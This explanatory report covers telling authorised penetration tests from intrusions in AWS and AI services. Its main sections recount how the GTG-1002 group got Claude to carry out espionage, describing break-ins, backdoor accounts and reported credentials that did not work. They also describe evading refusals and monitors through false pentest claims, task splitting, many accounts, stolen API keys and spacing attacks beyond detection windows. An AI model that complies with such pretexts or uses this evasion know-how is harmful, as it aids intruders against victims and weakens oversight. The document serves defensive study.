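AWS rents computers, storage and other services to many customers who share its infrastructure. It used to require permission for security tests but dropped this rule for some of its most important services in 2019, according to GeekWire. AWS now lets customers run penetration tests against or from resources in their own accounts without approval. They may not test AWS's own services or infrastructure.

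A 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* lists eight groups of services that customers may test, including rented machines and databases. It bans denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic and could disrupt other customers. Customers who want to simulate one must follow a separate policy, which allows approved partners to run the simulation for them.

Customers still need to ask AWS before some other exercises, including red teaming, simulated phishing and malware tests. They have to provide the dates, the accounts and assets involved, a description and a phone number, which is much of what the insurer put in its rules of engagement. AWS can check these details if one of the exercises looks like an attack. Customers don't have to send AWS anything before an ordinary penetration test. Such tests overlap with the exercises that need approval, and a customer planning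 a long, realistic penetration test may not know which rule applies.

### Two kinds of GuardDuty finding

AWS's GuardDuty has a set of "PenTest" findings, which are essentially indicators. *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes them for Kali, Parrot and Pentoo, three versions of Linux that come with security tools. If someone uses a customer's credentials to send AWS a command from a machine running Kali, GuardDuty raises a medium-severity finding. AWS acknowledges that both security professionals and attackers use Kali.

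An intruder can avoid this finding by using a different operating system. In the forum thread *Why doesn't access from Kali Linux appear in GuardDuty*, a customer connected from Kali to an Ubuntu machine and sent the commands from there without triggering a finding. A comparable rule, detection.fyi's *AWS CLI with Kali Linux Fingerprint Identified*, looks for Kali's name in the user agent, a line of text that identifies the software sending a request. An attacker can change that text.

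In December 2024, AWS launched attack-sequence findings, which are based on behaviour. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection* explains that GuardDuty combines events from several sources, including weak signals that wouldn't justify an alert on their own. For example, an attacker might break into a cloud machine, gain more privileges, set up a way to return and then copy data out of storage. GuardDuty looks for such sequences within a rolling 24-hour window and rates all of them as critical. In December 2025, AWS extended the method to groups of rented machines and to clusters of containers, which are isolated packages of software (*Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS*, 2025).

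The following results are inferred from these descriptions, and nobody has measured them:

| Activity | Kali finding | Attack-sequence finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tester lists the client's machines from Kali | Yes | Probably not |
| Tester carries out a full attack from Kali in one afternoon | Yes | Probably |
| Intruder does the same from Ubuntu | No | Probably |
| Intruder works from Ubuntu, taking one step every two days | No | Probably not |

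The Kali finding performs worst here because it flags both testers and neither intruder. The attack-sequence finding detects the faster intruder but also gives a thorough tester the highest severity rating. A patient group like Volt Typhoon might avoid it by spreading its work over more than 24 hours.

Exemptions weaken attack-sequence findings further, because GuardDuty leaves archived findings out of its sequences. If a customer suppresses the early steps of a test, GuardDuty may miss a real attack that begins the same way.

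### What a cloud provider can and can't check

When somebody uses a cloud machine's credentials from a different AWS account, AWS's GuardDuty checks whether the two accounts belong to the same organisation. If they do, it lowers the alert's severity from high to medium. This helps in-house testers, but a hired firm's activity from its own account would be rated high, the same as an intruder's.

AWS advises the customer to ask the owner of the credentials whether the activity was expected. If the activity continues, GuardDuty learns to treat it as normal and stops raising that finding for the remote account. This reduces repeated alerts about legitimate users, but also about any intruder whom nobody investigated.

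A cloud provider could also notice one rented machine attacking hundreds of unrelated organisations, while each victim sees only the attack on itself. A penetration tester would rarely have that many clients at once. This pattern doesn't prove misuse, however, because some researchers and security companies scan the whole internet.

A cloud provider can't see whether the target's owner gave permission for a penetration test. Suppose a shop's owner hires a firm for a surprise test, and the firm works from a machine rented from AWS. The shop's administrator reports the attack to AWS. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, AWS notifies the customer responsible, in this case the testing firm, which can explain why it thinks the activity isn't abusive. AWS doesn't tell the administrator who the customer is.

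The firm would reply that it has permission, but a criminal could send the same reply. AWS could ask the shop, but the administrator who made the report would say there was no test, so AWS would have to reach the owner to learn the truth. Checking customers' identities, as some AI companies do for security professionals, would make a liar easier to trace, but it wouldn't show which systems a customer is allowed to attack.

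If AWS suspends a resource, it tries to disable only the one involved. The testing firm might therefore lose one rented machine while it sorts out the misunderstanding, but could keep working for its other clients.

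## GTG-1002: an AI agent told that its attacks were a penetration test

A cloud provider can see that a customer is attacking somebody but not whether the target agreed to it. Companies that sell access to AI models have the same problem, and their customers can also lie to the model. In September 2025, a group of hackers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was helping with security tests and used it to break into companies and government agencies.

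### The September 2025 campaign

The main account of the attacks is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group behind them GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

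The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run code by itself. They built a framework around it that divided each attack into tasks, assigned them to separate copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude ran ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. It reached them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. The group wrote little malware of its own and mostly wrote code to connect the parts.

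In one break-in that Anthropic describes, Claude scanned the target, listed its services and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Claude wrote an exploit, checked that it worked by getting the server to call back, and produced a report. A human operator read the report and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and started mapping the internal services. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator for two to ten minutes.

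In another example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes, created a backdoor account and sorted the data by its intelligence value. This took Claude 2 to 6 hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work without human input. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says each campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions. The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. In the two examples, the operator's share of the time could range from about 1% to 14%.

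The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built it and that this was the hardest part. He thinks the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Claude also made mistakes. It reported stolen credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

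### Why the requests looked harmless

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The operators got around this partly by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was taking part in defensive tests. Real testers ask for the same kind of help, so the story was plausible. Claude had only the operators' word, whereas a company that hires a tester can compare an alert with the rules of engagement.

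A user's claim to have permission is very weak evidence that they do. Suppose that 60% of real testers tell the model they have permission, and that 80% of intruders pretend to. The claim is then 1.33 times as likely to come from an intruder (0.8 ÷ 0.6), so it slightly raises the odds of an attack. These percentages are invented, but anyone can easily make the claim, so it can't lower the odds much once intruders know it works.

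The group also split its attacks into tasks that revealed little by themselves. An administrator might ask which services a server is running or whether a password still works. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified under oath to the US Congress in December 2025. He said that the group created many accounts, and that separate copies of Claude worked on parts of the attacks on different targets (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

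Splitting the work probably doesn't fully explain why Claude complied, though. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote files recording the stolen credentials, the extracted data and the full course of each attack. A copy of Claude that wrote or read such a file would have seen most of the attack. It is also odd for a tester to want a stolen database sorted by intelligence value. The false claim that this was a security test presumably mattered more at those points, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published the operators' prompts.

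### How Anthropic found the campaign

Anthropic's report says only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Graham told Congress that the company runs several automated systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, and that one of them prompted a human investigation, but he didn't say which. If it was a YARA rule, like those Google wrote for Cobalt Strike, the first alert came from something close to an indicator, and behavioural analysis started only afterwards.

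The alert came within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. In Anthropic's two examples, breaking in and extracting a database's contents would take Claude three to ten hours in total. The group therefore had plenty of time to steal from its first victims before Anthropic began investigating.

The investigation took another ten days. Investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Once they had linked the accounts, they could see that the small tasks formed a sequence from scanning to theft across about 30 targets. The accounts also connected through a hidden network that the group controlled. This is a useful clue that the work was not an authorised penetration test, since rules of engagement normally list the testers' IP addresses.

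The combined records also showed when the operators worked. Graham said they followed the Chinese working day, stopped for lunch and observed national holidays, and Klein told CyberScoop they took weekends off. This schedule, the choice of targets and the technical evidence helped Anthropic attribute the campaign to China. The schedule is weak evidence of intent, however, because the staff of an honest Chinese security firm would probably keep the same hours.

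Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and developing new ways to investigate attacks spread over many accounts. It gave no figures for how much sooner these changes would have caught GTG-1002, or how many legitimate testers the new classifiers interrupted.

That downside could be serious if the rules are crude. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule might have caught GTG-1002 early, but it would also flag every company that asks Claude to check its own website. Honest requests must vastly outnumber espionage campaigns, so nearly all the alerts would be false. Some AI companies verify the identity of security professionals instead.

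### Signals in one request and in the whole campaign

The table separates what an AI company could see in a single request from what it could see only across many requests. The last column is inferred from how testers usually work.

| Signal | Visible in one request? | Would an authorised test show it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a scanner or an exploit | Yes | Yes |
| Claim to work for a security firm | Yes | Often |
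| Several requests a second | No | Yes, if the tester uses an AI agent |
| About 30 unrelated targets | No | Rarely |
| Progress from scanning to bulk theft | No | Rarely |
| Sorting stolen data by intelligence value | Perhaps, depending on the wording | Almost never |

The request rate got a lot of attention, partly because Anthropic had to correct it. Its post originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but a day later Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing, so it is good evidence of automation.

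A rapid stream of requests is poor evidence of misuse, because honest testers automate their work too. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten participants in a live network test. A company that used such an agent would produce the same pattern.

The number of targets is more informative, as it is for a cloud provider, and it becomes visible during scanning, before anyone has lost data. But a bug-bounty hunter, who earns rewards for finding flaws in companies' systems, may legitimately test dozens of unrelated companies. Progress from scanning to bulk theft is even stronger evidence, but it comes too late to protect that victim.

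Weak signals can also become useful in large numbers. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of a tester's requests and 3% of an intruder's. A single flag is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the intruder, but after 5,000 requests each, the tester should have about 100 flags and the intruder about 150. The tester's count would typically vary by around 10 flags by chance, so a difference of 50 is clear.

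If the intruder spreads those requests over 50 accounts, each account makes 100 requests and gets about three flags, compared with two for a tester who makes the same number. The typical variation is 1.4 flags, so no single account stands out. The calculation assumes that flags are independent, but in practice they wouldn't be, because an intruder who finds wording that works will reuse it. It still shows how GTG-1002 could benefit from using many accounts, and why an AI company needs to link them.

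### The critics' case

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Their most practical complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, so other companies couldn't search their logs for the same intruders. *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that Anthropic didn't answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

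In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist called djnn objects that readers can verify very little of Anthropic's report. For example, it doesn't name the tools that Claude used. The Stack contrasts it with a report that the security company Volexity published a month earlier, about another suspected Chinese group that seemed to use language models. Volexity's report included indicators and described the group's methods.

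Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those partners, but not a small chemical company without such an agreement. Even if the group had since changed its addresses, a public list could have helped past victims discover the break-in.

Independent confirmation is also missing. Anthropic didn't name the victims. MITRE ATT&CK's entry matches the campaign to more than 20 catalogued techniques, but it takes these details from Anthropic's own report. Graham's sworn testimony makes it less likely that the company invented anything, though he works for Anthropic.

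Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and a story about Claude doing the work of ten hackers is also a kind of advertisement. These interests are a good reason to want outside evidence, but they don't show that the report is wrong.

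Other critics doubted that Claude had been as independent as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler asks why models would obey attackers 90% of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. The Stanford result that Coates cited is a partial answer, since the researchers also got good work out of an AI agent. Like Claude, that agent made some false claims, but about 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid.

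Ars Technica also asks whether human hackers would have broken into more of the 30 targets. Nobody can tell, because Anthropic offers no comparison. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that the company hadn't shown which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done anyway.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued that the report should change almost nothing for defenders, because existing detections already cover the tools that Claude used. He is probably mostly right about the victims' own networks, since a port scan looks much the same whether a person or a model starts it. But some of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the others failed because defenders noticed them, the targets were secure or Claude made mistakes.

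The critics are right that outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. It is much easier to believe the more modest claim that hackers used Claude to run ordinary tools against many targets at once. In September 2026, Anthropic described several more groups that did so, and this time it published some indicators, including attackers' IP addresses.

### Attackers with scope files and bug bounties

By then, other attackers didn't need to repeat the work Klein had called the hardest part, because public agent frameworks such as PentAGI provided much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself. Anthropic found attackers using these frameworks or programs derived from them. Such a framework is a dual-use tool like Metasploit, but it also decides which tool to run next.

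One of these attackers, GTG-50020, organised its work much like a penetration-testing firm. This Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor had earlier taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then attacked about 30 companies in the AI industry in roughly four days.

The operator kept a scope file for each target. The file started a workflow in which several agents looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. The workflow then retested the findings, reported those that gave working access, and moved on to the next target. An honest tester could use the same workflow, but GTG-50020 chose its own scope without the system owner's agreement, which an authorised test requires. An investigator who found one of these files would learn what the operator meant to attack, but not whether the owner had agreed to it.

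GTG-50020 also ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against web applications. Its agents looked for flaws and exploited them on live systems without supervision, whereas GTG-1002's operators had approved each move from scanning to exploitation. A client can allow a tester to do this, so even unsupervised exploitation doesn't prove misuse. GTG-50020's later actions, such as using AI keys stolen from one victim to attack others, were much clearer evidence.

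Another case is even harder to classify, because the attacker may have had real permission for part of the work. Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them claimed to have received payments of $2,000 and $5,000 through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

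A company with a bug-bounty programme invites outsiders to look for flaws under published rules and pays them for useful reports. It often doesn't know in advance who will take part, so it can't give its defenders a list of testers' names and addresses. An intruder can use the programme as cover to look for flaws, then report one for the reward and exploit another to steal data.

Anthropic reports the payments as the attacker's claim and doesn't say that it confirmed them. If they were real, a suspect could answer an accusation with a payment record from the victim. The record would show that the company had accepted a report from this person, but permission to find and report flaws doesn't cover taking customers' data or demanding money for it. A defender would still have to compare each action with the programme's rules.

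## Anthropic's monitoring across sessions and accounts

Anthropic saw the full extent of GTG-1002's campaign only after its investigators linked small tasks from many accounts. Cross-session monitoring makes such links routinely, by analysing activity over many requests, sessions or accounts instead of judging each request alone. It works only if somebody keeps the requests long enough to compare them, and many of Anthropic's business customers had agreements under which Anthropic didn't keep them.

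### Five requests that form an intrusion

In a hypothetical case, someone sends an AI model five requests in one week, each in a new session.

| Request | Ordinary reason | Use in an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| List the software versions that these web servers report | Planning updates | Finding a server with a known flaw |
| Write a check for a published flaw in a file-upload plug-in | Deciding whether an update is urgent | Confirming a way in |
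| Fix a script that logs in to a database with a password from a settings file | Repairing a website | Using a stolen password |
| Export the customer table in batches of 10,000 rows | Moving to a new database | Collecting the data |
| Compress the files and upload them to a storage account | Making a backup | Sending the data out |

A model that refused all five requests would be useless to web developers. But if the requests all concern the same server, they follow the steps of a break-in, from finding a flaw to taking the data.

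Even when linked, the five requests don't prove that a break-in happened. A developer who has taken over a neglected online shop might send the same requests while moving it to a new host. Linking them reveals the sequence and gives an investigator one customer and one server to ask about, but it doesn't show whether the server's owner agreed to the work.

Some attacks on the model itself also need many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeded would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A single refused request is weak evidence of an attack, but hundreds of nearly identical ones from the same account are hard to explain innocently.

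### From single exchanges to linked accounts

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several layers of checks for misuse. Classifiers, which are versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training, examine conversations as they happen. Anthropic can run several at once, each for a different kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer with added instructions or stop it entirely. It also investigates patterns of violations and can warn or ban the account. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), so they can't cost much to run. Their mistakes can also block honest defenders.

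The next layer is hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, and a second step analyses the summaries together to find problems with the account as a whole. Anthropic uses this to monitor for possible cyber misuse and to monitor use of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. In the hypothetical case, the second step would compare five short summaries instead of five long transcripts. The result depends on which details the summaries keep. For example, the summary "Fixed a database script" leaves out the server's name, which may be the only detail connecting that session to the others.

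Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for patterns the automated systems may have missed. It compares an account's activity with typical use, much as a company compares an administrator's logins with a baseline. It also checks Anthropic's data against outside reports and watches hacker forums.

Repeated text is one possible link between accounts. In the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, some actors reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. If the same unusual file appears in 20 accounts, one group probably controls them all. But matching text can also link unrelated people. Matching the standard instructions of a public framework such as PentAGI, for example, would link criminals with every honest tester who had downloaded it.

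### Self-assessment of a whole conversation

Anthropic's 2025 description gives no detection or error rates for these layers, but *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for a newer one. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation contains a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

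This takes little compute because Claude has just processed the conversation, and the intermediate results are still in memory. Claude only has to read the extra instruction and write a few words. A separate classifier would have to process the entire conversation again.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude misuse that both methods missed.

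A 1% false-positive rate can still create a lot of review work. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and self-assessment would flag 1% of the rest. Self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 plus about 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. The priority score is therefore very important, because it determines which conversations people read first.

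Self-assessment should help when an attacker splits a task within one conversation, because Claude can consider all the earlier requests, but if the attacker starts a new session for each request, Claude assesses each one separately. The method may also fail when a user has convinced Claude that an attack is an authorised test, because the same model then has to judge whether the conversation is safe. It is still useful alongside other methods. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed.

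### GTG-10007's campaign memory

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 gives an example of the activity that cross-session monitoring has to catch. A group the company calls GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, energy companies, hospitals and government agencies. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They stole hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company.

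The group saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions, so a new session could continue where the last one had stopped. In each "agent swarm", a lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel. A classifier that examined one subagent's session might have had only a narrow task to assess, like one of the five in the hypothetical case.

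The saved records could also have helped a monitor detect the campaign. An agent that resumed the campaign had to load some of them, so its session may have contained both the target list and the stolen passwords. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the group this way.

Connecting GTG-10007's different kinds of work would have been especially informative. One part of the group searched security products for unknown flaws and tested exploits on copies in its own lab. Honest researchers do this too, and one of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company. The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of network appliance on government systems. The lab work looks legitimate until an investigator connects it to those attacks, which might come weeks later.

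### Why a stolen key gives an attacker cover

Investigators could at least trace GTG-10007's activity to the group's own accounts, but an attacker who uses a stolen API key appears to be the customer who owns it. An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request so the AI company knows which customer to serve and bill. Customers sometimes accidentally leave their keys in public code, mobile apps or shared software packages.

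In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched public software containers for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. It also rotated requests among the keys, which mixed the hacktivist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

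Anthropic lists three benefits of stealing a key: the thief can sell it, use computing power that someone else pays for, and hide behind the owner's identity. The last is a serious problem for misuse detection. Suppose a thief uses a bakery chain's key. The account has a payment history and months of harmless requests, and checking the customer's identity wouldn't help because the bakery is a real company. Blocking the key might shut down the bakery's ordering system.

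Rotating keys makes an attacker's extra traffic harder to notice. In an invented example, each key's owner normally sends about 20,000 requests a day, the daily total typically varies by 1,000, and an attacker sends another 3,000. On one key, that is three times the normal variation and might trigger an alert. Spread over 30 keys, it is 100 requests each, or a tenth of the normal variation.

The content of requests made with a stolen key may still reveal the theft, since a bakery's chatbot has no obvious reason to work on a WordPress exploit. The theft is harder to spot if the key belongs to a web-security company. The best evidence might be that 30 unrelated customers have started asking about the same political party's website. Seeing this requires comparing requests from different customers.

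The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020 automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it obtained them.

### The 30-day rule

Many regulated companies use AI models under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses. There are exceptions for legal requirements and for combating misuse, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Anthropic could therefore count how often a customer's requests had triggered a classifier, but it generally couldn't review earlier requests that hadn't triggered one.

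From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required that data from its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, be kept for 30 days. The change affected businesses with zero retention, since Anthropic already kept data from consumer accounts. By default, no employee could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flagged something, and each access went into a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

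Anthropic expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*) and worried about losing business if competitors didn't follow. Customers did object. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many generally accepted the security argument but would have had to notify their own clients and change contracts before letting another company store their data. Some also had to follow strict rules about who could see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

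Anthropic's reason for choosing 30 days is unclear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without showing that 30 days is the right one. Thirty days would cover most of GTG-50029's month-long campaign, but would be too short to connect two thefts nine months apart, like those in some Volt Typhoon intrusions. GTG-10007 could keep its own campaign records for as long as it liked.

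The cyberattacks in the September threat report also don't test the new rule, which applies only to Mythos-class models. Anthropic says the attacks all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it credits the extra safeguards on its most capable models for the lack of cyber misuse there. Preparing for similar attacks using those models is reasonable, but the cases don't show that 30 days of retention would stop them.

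### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers. Eligible companies could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready, so Anthropic presumably accepted less cross-session monitoring of them for several months. The public beta opened on 23 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers.

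EFS moves the stored conversations into the customer's own cloud account. The process works roughly like this:

1. The customer sends a request to Claude, and Anthropic's usual safeguards check it in real time.
2. The system writes an encrypted record to the customer's cloud storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that this can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
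3. The record stays there for 30 days. The customer holds the encryption keys and controls the access policies and audit logs.
4. Automated software scans the stored records for patterns across requests. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans".
5. If the software finds a possible threat, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, and the customer's security team investigates.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations. The scans look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

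Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that a Safety Case contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It doesn't include the prompts or responses. Customers can send the case to the system where they already collect other security alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't open the related conversations.

Abdullahi says the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, but Exame, citing the documentation, says the team can't directly read the protected records in its own storage. Both accounts could be true if the customer keeps separate logs of its conversations with Claude and uses the identifiers to find the right ones. A customer without such logs might struggle to judge an alert.

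On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests through the Messages API, the main interface through which software uses Claude. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, Claude Managed Agents sessions or the stored results of batch jobs, so a bank that uploads confidential documents can't assume that they stay only in its own cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available when the beta opened.

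Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor the press reports on the beta give a detection rate or a false-positive rate for EFS. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't said how much past traffic the scans consider at once. An attacker might avoid detection by leaving enough time between steps. The storage limit means the scans can cover at most 30 days of traffic, but the actual window could be much shorter.

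The speed of the response matters too. In one breach Anthropic described, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud in about three hours. Even a prompt Safety Case won't help much if nobody reads it until after the weekend. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and the storage fees should be small, so staffing the alert queue could be the main cost for many customers.

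### What customer-controlled monitoring gains and loses

The case for retention is strongest when someone has stolen a customer's API key. The theft harms the customer, who may not notice it without help. A scan could find requests that don't match the customer's usual work. The customer can then quickly check whether its own staff sent them and, if they didn't, replace the key.

EFS may also benefit authorised testers. Suppose a bank's red team uses Claude to attack the bank's test servers, and a scan flags the sequence. Anthropic couldn't easily tell whether the bank had agreed to the attack, but the bank can compare the Safety Case with its rules of engagement.

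Privacy is a good reason to keep the conversations away from the AI company. A law firm's prompts might reveal a client's defence, and a bank's might reveal a planned merger. A central store of such prompts would attract hackers, even if every employee followed the rules. Under EFS, a company can leave its conversations in an environment its security team already protects.

Customers still have to accept some monitoring. The Stack notes that they must store data that Anthropic's systems can examine. The scanning software has to read conversations to detect misuse, even when customers hold the encryption keys. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" covers, including metadata and safety signals. For example, an alert could reveal that someone at a particular bank had apparently tried to build a cyber weapon,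 even if it didn't quote the conversation.

EFS also makes detection harder, because Anthropic's investigators can't read the conversations to reconstruct a campaign like GTG-1002's, and each customer's security team sees only its own company's part of an attack. If a hacktivist rotates requests among 30 companies' keys, each team might find a few odd requests and close the case. Anthropic could still notice 30 similar alerts if the metadata is detailed enough. In its September announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but doesn't explain whether the software can compare one company's stored conversations with another's.

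The customer may also be the attacker, in which case an alert would warn a group like GTG-10007 that its activity had been detected. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should exclude most such groups, and its own copy of the alert provides another check. The arrangement still depends heavily on choosing trustworthy customers.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach, offering zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It has been testing a system, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on in August. Like EFS, it looks for misuse across related interactions, and OpenAI gave the same reason for needing it: some risks only become visible over time.

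| Arrangement | Where the conversations are stored | Who holds the encryption keys | What the AI company's staff can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June 2026 rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, if it is eligible and opts in | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's EFS | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | Alerts and metadata |
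| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure or with OpenAI | The customer, if OpenAI stores the data | A narrowly defined safety signal |

As described, EFS and OpenAI's system make similar tradeoffs. OpenAI planned a wider release and a technical paper for September, after the Axios report. It has also begun early tests of private inference, which Metz describes as hiding prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its systems process them. This would protect customers' data more than EFS does. To detect misuse as well, OpenAI would probably have to run its classifiers inside the same protected environment, where its investigators couldn't check suspicious conversations themselves.

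## Verified access to AI models for security professionals

Monitoring can link suspicious requests after they arrive, but an AI company still has to decide whether to answer each one. A request for a working exploit can read the same whether it comes from a penetration tester or an extortionist. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both built programmes that address this by checking who is asking. Security professionals who pass the checks get help that other users don't.

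In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who want help with exploits, 9,900 have honest reasons and 100 are intruders. If 60% of the honest people and 2% of the intruders pass verification, the verified group contains 5,940 honest people and two intruders, so the company can be permissive with it. The other 3,960 honest people, who failed verification or never applied, outnumber the remaining intruders by about 40 to 1. Being unverified is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, and strict rules for unverified users mostly affect honest people.

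### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In May it launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products, and on 10 August it added two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*). OpenAI now says Daybreak Access and Trusted Access for Cyber are the same programme.

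Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms logins. Organisations must describe their security work and give OpenAI information to verify. Red requires stronger checks. Signing a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on access for particular staff or projects. Customers may use this access only for their own internal security work, not in a product that outsiders can reach.

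This table shows OpenAI's terms at the end of November 2026. The last row comes from its August announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks, vulnerability research |
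| Who can apply | Nobody needs to | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
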